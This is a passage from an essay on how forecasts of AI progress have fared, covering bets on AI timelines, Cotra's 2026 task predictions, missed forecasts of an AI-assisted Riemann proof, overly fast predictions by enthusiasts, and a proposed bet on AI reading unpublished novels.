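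Besiroglu had once expected slower progress himself. In 2022 he and Matthew Barnett bet against people who expected AGI within a few years. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would lose if two or more milestones on a list were met by 2026. The list included an olympiad gold medal, high scores on two benchmarks and a dishwashing robot, so they could have lost to a model that only answered exam questions. Both conceded in 2023.

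Cotra's forecasts covered a wider range of tasks. In January 2026, Cotra forecast two tasks in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80 percent chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance of doing the harder one.

| Area | 80 percent task | In August | 20 percent task | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not met |
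| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not yet |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Write a ten-hour text adventure as good as a classic | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Good enough mathematics, doubtful writing |

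Several systems scored 42 out of 42 at the olympiad. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than expected, but added that easily specified tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI. This caveat applies to nearly every bet described here, because people bet on results they can check. Developers can also train models on such results, so a record of bets probably makes progress look more general than it is.

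Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 essay *What will GPT-2030 look like?* forecast that a language model of 2030 would be superhuman at specific tasks such as programming, hacking and mathematics. The forecast already looks close to right for proving theorems, four years early, but it is too soon to score it as a whole.

### How people missed the Riemann proof

Mowshowitz shows that in July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and that just before Alpöge released one, they still expected it around 2035. This record makes the forecasts look worse than they were, because many forecasters enter a date and never update it. Suppose 60 of 100 people entered 2045 a year ago, and the other 40 have just changed their answer to 2030. The median is still 2045, although everyone who has thought about the question recently says 2030. Mowshowitz therefore assumes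 that the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

Even setting aside the problem of old entries, few people expected it that year. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at a dinner the night before the announcement suggested to him that an AI proof was still several years away. He says he answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

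Claude did no better. It put the chance of such an effort succeeding within a 40-day window at 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". Its worst mistake was not to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. Under the scoring rule used for predicting the murderer's name, the penalty for a forecast of 0.05 percent is log₂(1/0.0005), or about 11 bits, compared with 4.3 bits for a forecast of 5 percent.

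### Forecasts that were too fast

Enthusiasts have at least as long a record of failed predictions as sceptics. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1967 that artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation (Fortune, 2024). In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin promised driverless cars for everyone within five years. Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026, he gave the end of 2027 as the date for superhuman performance at anything digital.

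AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September, and only one, olympiad gold in 2025, had come true. The four misses included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The ledger picks the loudest predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often enthusiasts are right.

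AI has also affected the economy more slowly than many expected. In September, Marcus cited new estimates from the San Francisco Federal Reserve as evidence that AI had hardly changed productivity growth so far.

Most of these misses involve cars, hospitals or offices, where a good demonstration still has to become something people can rely on every day. But enthusiasts have also been too early about tasks with checkable answers. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that gave a 60 percent chance of an OpenAI reasoning model solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward each, in 2025. No model did, but the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was settled less than eleven months after the deadline.

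### What people are forecasting now

The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In the week after the Riemann proof, the market's probability that someone would settle it before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent. Mowshowitz thought that 5 percent had been too low and that the jump was an overreaction. The market also gave a 16 percent chance of a verified answer within 37 days, which he thought too high, while its odds for 2029 and later were too low to make sense. These prices reflect people's unsettled expectations and are poor evidence of when a solution will come.

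In 2025, Sevilla and Edelman forecast that AI companies might earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, enough to double economic growth from about 2 percent a year. They also discussed growth of 10 percent by 2035. The AI100 panel's forecast that other methods will take over from scaling will be harder to score until people agree on what counts as scaling.

Marcus has made some checkable predictions for 2029. According to Manifold, he predicts that driverless taxis will operate in fewer than half of the world's cities with over 100,000 people, and that humanoid home robots over five feet tall will still be demonstrations.

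AI systems can now make forecasts too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) notes that researchers still have to find out how well this skill carries over to less standard questions, such as what would happen if some other event occurred. Claude's forecast about the Riemann hypothesis is a reason not to treat an AI forecaster as a neutral authority on AI.

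### Why some bets settle and others don't

The forecasts of Olympiad gold and a Riemann proof left little to argue about because people outside the dispute had already defined success. The image bet needed a judge, but only for questions such as whether an orange-looking ball was red. The words "understand", "reliably" and "arbitrary" are much harder to apply. Marcus's list for 2029 doesn't specify, for example, whether a system that gets one answer in a hundred wrong is reliable enough.

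People who run prediction markets have had to fill such gaps themselves. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* replaces "arbitrary" with at least 75 percent of the proofs that mathematicians post on a large preprint server in 2029. Its creator also had to name a judge and decide whether "in 2029" meant the start or the end of the year.

Precise wording makes a bet easier to settle but can make it narrower than the original claim. Marcus made this complaint about the five image prompts. The two sides can avoid this problem by agreeing on how to choose the test items and keeping the items secret until the test.

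### A bet about reading novels

Marcus's claim about novels could become a bet on these terms:

1. By December 31, 2028, one AI system reads 30 unpublished novels. It may take notes but can't use the internet.
2. Five regular readers of fiction read each novel under the same conditions.
3. Editors write 20 questions about each book, covering motives, jokes and things the text implies without stating. Ten of the books are detective novels without their last chapter, and one question asks who did it and why.
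4. Each side names a judge, and those two choose a third. They grade the answers without knowing who wrote them.
5. The believer wins if the system's share of correct answers is no more than five percentage points below the readers' average, and it invents events no more often than they do. Only its first attempt counts.

Because the books are unpublished, the sceptic need not worry that the system saw them in training. The system is compared with readers, so the believer does not have to show that it is perfect. If it answers about 90 percent of the 600 questions correctly, chance would seldom move its score by more than two or three percentage points, so luck alone is unlikely to turn a clear failure into a win. The detective novels would also test Sutskever's best-known example on endings no model could have seen.

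In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 99 percent chance that before 2030 AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it. Anyone who agrees with that forecast should be willing to risk nearly $99 to win $1 on it.
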